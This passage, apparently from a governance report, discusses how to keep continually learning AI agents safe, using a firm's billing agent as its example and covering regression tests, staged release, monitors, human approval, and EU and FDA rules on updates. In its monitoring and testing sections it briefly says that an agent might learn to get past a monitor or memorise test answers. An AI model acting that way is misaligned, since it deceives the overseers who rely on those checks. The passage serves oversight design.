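A fixed regression test repeats the same cases after every update to check that the agent can still do what it could before. The accounts firm might use 300 old bills with known answers. An agent with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, at least for similar bills. But somebody has to write new answers when a rule changes, as the courier rule did in June. The firm should also test a copy of the agent and discard the copy's memories afterwards, or the agent may learn the answers.

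The firm should compare each version with the original as well as the previous one. If it accepts any update that lowers accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points, accuracy could fall from 95% to 75% over 100 updates without any update failing the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes "drift bounds", which would require a new evaluation when a system differs too much from the version that testers approved. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update, though the tools to do this don't exist yet.

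In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of the work first. This limits the damage from a bad update but delays the benefit of a good one. It works best at large scale, because a fault may not show up in a small number of tasks. If the new version files 20 bills, a fault that affects 5% of bills has a 64% chance of affecting at least one of them, while a fault that affects 1% has only an 18% chance.

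Versioned memory takes up storage, and somebody has to decide which old records to keep. Rollback is useful only if the firm notices the fault, knows when it began and has a tested version to return to.

Limits on what may change can prevent some faults entirely. The firm could let the agent add notes about a client but not edit the general tax rules, though the agent then couldn't correct a tax rule that is wrong. The memory experiments show that freezing an agent's weights doesn't keep its behaviour from changing, so the most important limits should be outside the agent. For example, if the bank's software requires a second signature for payments over $5,000, the agent can't bypass that rule by changing its notes.

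A monitor can also review the agent's work and let the agent learn only from approved examples. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that the monitor must keep its scores away from the agent. If the agent learns from them, it may learn how to get past the monitor.

Human approval is the most direct safeguard for lasting changes, but it takes time. If the agent proposes a note for one in ten of its 400 monthly bills, the manager has 40 notes to review, which takes 80 minutes a month at two minutes per note. She may also start approving them without reading carefully. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent save a preference for one client without approval, but require approval for anything that affects payments, tax or several clients. For a weight update, she would have to approve the training examples and test results instead of notes.

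### What the law allows without new approval

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only files a firm's courier bills wouldn't normally count as high-risk. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

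Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a credit system has no repayment data for the people it rejected, so learning only from the people it accepted could reinforce its earlier mistakes.

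Article 43(4) requires a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" to have a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A learning system can change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A change outside that plan needs a new assessment if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

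In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives medical device makers a similar option. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The updates can be automatic or manual, and can apply to every device or only to those at a particular hospital. For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain software that finds tumours on scans and release a new version only if it still detects a set share of the tumours in a fixed test. Teaching the software to diagnose a different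 disease would normally require a new submission.

Both systems suit planned improvements better than open-ended learning. The accounts firm couldn't have predicted the Harlow exception, but it could have planned for the agent to save billing exceptions for individual clients, with limits on what they may affect. A plan that let the agent learn anything useful would be much harder to test, because nobody could say in advance which changes it covered.
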